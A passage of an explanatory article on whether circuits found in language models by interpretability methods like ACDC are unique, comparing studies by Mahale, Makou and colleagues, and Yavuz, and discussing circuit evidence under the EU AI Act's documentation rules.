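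Another of the paper's experiments bears more directly on relative uniqueness. ACDC, a widely used search method, considers connections one at a time and removes those whose loss changes the output by less than a set threshold. The experiment varied only the order in which ACDC considered the heads within a layer. In one version of the test, the circuits had 353 connections on average and were about 91 per cent accurate. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

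Duplicate routes can produce this result. Suppose a network has two routes to the right answer and either is enough. ACDC can remove whichever route it considers first, because the other still works, but it must then keep the second. The order therefore determines which route it keeps. Each circuit is a sufficient set, like one of the two sufficient reasons for the loan refusal. A complete answer would list every sufficient set, but this is infeasible for a model with 32,491 connections.

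### Seven choices and 7,561 claims

Researchers make many other choices when they search for a circuit. In a preprint from August 2026, Mahale varied seven of them, using only options from published work, and fixed the plan before the main run. A simple program then turned each circuit into a standard claim about which layers it was concentrated in and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

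Of the 18,480 planned combinations, 2,640 used a search objective that crashed in the software. That left 15,840, but for 8,279 of these no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each gave a claim. Mahale measured disagreement as the proportion of pairs with different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of claims, n is the number of times a particular claim occurred, and the sum covers the different claims. The result was 73.2 per cent. Standardising any one choice did not help much:

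| Choice | Options planned | Pairs that differ when this choice is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of the circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces the removed activity | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Altered sentences used for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| Form of the prompt | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random selection of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

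The most common claim, at 41.1 per cent of the total, was that the circuit was distributed and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers. Mahale says that these claims contradict each other.

Much of the conflict comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim. Judging by the counts, this was almost certainly the claim about early layers. If so, these circuits account for about 87 per cent of its occurrences. A circuit with 10,000 connections contains nearly a third of the model, so it barely narrows down where the behaviour occurs. The conflict between the two most common claims is therefore mostly between very large circuits and small ones.

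Mahale recognised that size was distorting the results, so he left it out of the claim and compared only circuits of equal size. Of these pairs, 27.1 per cent still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often, in 38.2 per cent of pairs, so the searches did better than chance. But the 27.1 per cent figure includes the very large circuits, which never disagreed with one another. Without them, his counts imply that about 45 per cent of equal-sized pairs disagreed, so disagreement is more common among the small circuits that researchers usually want.

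Circuit size also affects Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of its connections. A circuit of 10 connections entirely inside one of 10,000 would share 0.1 per cent by this measure. Given the number of circuits of each size, about 47 per cent of pairs could not have shared more than 4 per cent even if the smaller circuit had been part of the larger. The median is therefore weak evidence of how much circuits of similar size overlap.

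A consistency check should vary only the method, but the study also varies the question. Some performance measures test whether the circuit is enough for the task, while others test whether the model fails without it. Deleting activity also tests something different from replacing it, as in the tests of attention weights. The 73.2 per cent is therefore how often analysts' claims would differ if they left out their settings, rather than how often they give incompatible answers to one fully stated question. Such differences are still a serious problem because people often refer to "the circuit" for a task without naming any settings.

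The figures also depend on which combinations were kept. One performance measure rejected 0.3 per cent of its combinations and another rejected 78 per cent, so over half of the claims came from a single measure. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned to repeat it on a Pythia model but had not yet done so.

### Whether different circuits do the same job

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task was copying. After a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, the model should output D. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. They ran three ACDC searches for each model and set of words, which gave 75 circuits.

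The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared 38.5 per cent of their connections on average, compared with 36.6 per cent for two circuits for different bands. Some connections appeared for only one band but also helped with the others. Adding them to a core that all the circuits shared improved performance on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the connections' own band. Makou and colleagues call this apparent specialization in rare or common words "phantom specialization".

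To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six networks, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules used different components. In these networks, circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's data, but the connections specific to one rule did not help on the other rule's data.

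Mahale considered the objection that his circuits might also be different versions of one mechanism. He rejected it because they tended to get different sentences right. His measure was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two circuits are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is how often this would happen by chance. Suppose each of two circuits is right on 90 of 100 sentences and their mistakes are unrelated. We would expect both to be right on 81 sentences and both wrong on one, so they would agree on 82. Kappa would then be 0, although both circuits do the task well.

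Makou and colleagues calculated kappa too, and their values were also low:

| | Makou and colleagues, four larger models | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | One method, with settings chosen for each model | Six objectives with many settings |
| Circuits' performance | At least 80% of the full model's accuracy | From 51% to 95% correct, depending on size |
| Main test of function | Does a circuit work on other kinds of input? | Do two circuits get the same sentences right? |
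| Agreement on single examples | 78–93% | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 for the same band, 0.15–0.27 for different bands | 0.015 |

The two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues found that circuits which do the task well can replace one another, even though their occasional mistakes differ. Mahale found that circuits from very different settings have almost unrelated successes and failures. A third of his circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest did little better than guessing. He is right that circuits this varied are not interchangeable, but a low kappa cannot show that the accurate ones work differently. Kappa could also be low because two circuits were scored on different examples, and in both studies the random draws determined the examples. A better comparison would test all the accurate circuits from Mahale's collection on the same new sentences.

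Makou and colleagues' transfer tests also don't establish "one mechanism", because two circuits can do the same job by different steps, as the two programs for adding whole numbers do. They also swapped internal states between runs with rare and common words, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped state at least 94 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the intact model represents the answer the same way for both kinds of word. But they swapped states in the full model, not between circuits, so the experiment doesn't show that any two circuits take the same steps.

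### Why an unsure model has more alternatives

Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons on two-fact questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model first has to identify the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity at the last word with their activity from the simpler question of who the main character is. The model's preferred answer often changed from Scar to Simba. Replacing 12 random neurons in the same way never changed the preferred answer to any question.

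For the Lion King question, four of the 12 neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. The 17 cases in which two separate groups could each change the answer were unevenly distributed:

| Model | Answers that all 12 neurons changed | Cases with two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate groups were more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence as the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and the alternative. A difference of 4 means the model gives the right answer about 55 times the probability of the alternative. Below 4, 13 of 15 cases had separate groups, compared with 4 of 13 at or above it. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and describes the finding as exploratory.

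A simple calculation shows why we might expect this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the difference by 0.5. If the difference starts at 2, any five neurons are enough to reverse the answer, so two separate groups of five can each do it. If it starts at 4, it takes nine neurons to reverse the answer, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. The neurons work the same way in both cases. In Yavuz's data, adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of groups fairly well, so some of the alternatives may reflect how close the model was to changing its answer rather than several mechanisms.

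Another experiment shows that a group of neurons with a clear effect may still explain little about a particular answer. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent. Replacing their activity with activity recorded on questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The preference depended partly on a signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about the particular city.

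### What a company could file under the EU AI Act

These results matter outside research because the EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Mahale quotes the current text of Annex IV, which requires the documentation to include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

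According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the 2026 amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These duties include the documentation in Annex IV. Article 86 gives individuals a right and is in a different chapter of the Act, so the same dates may not apply to it.

Mahale considers circuits an obvious source of evidence for the documentation. He proposes that a company should file a claim about a circuit only if enough of the defensible settings lead to it. His most lenient version requires 80 per cent of those settings, but only 41.1 per cent led to the most common claim about GPT-2. The test would expose a company that had tried many settings and reported the most convenient result.

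But a company could pass the test by making its claim vaguer, since a vague enough statement would fit every circuit. When Mahale reduced the explanation for an affected person to a choice between two statements, the more common one reached 72.9 per cent. The result also depends on which settings are on the list, and wide agreement would not prove the claim true if most of the settings shared a weakness.

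The wording Mahale quotes does not mention circuits, and "general logic" seems closer to the three steps for choosing a name than to a list of layers. Mahale's claims do not describe those steps, so his results do not show whether analysts would agree about them. A circuit for a whole task also explains a single decision poorly, because researchers find the circuit by averaging over many inputs.

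A company that does file a circuit could avoid much of the conflict by stating its settings. It could say, for example, that a set of connections is enough for 95 per cent accuracy on specified sentences when everything else is set to zero. A second analyst could check that statement by running the model, and it would still be true if another set of connections also worked.
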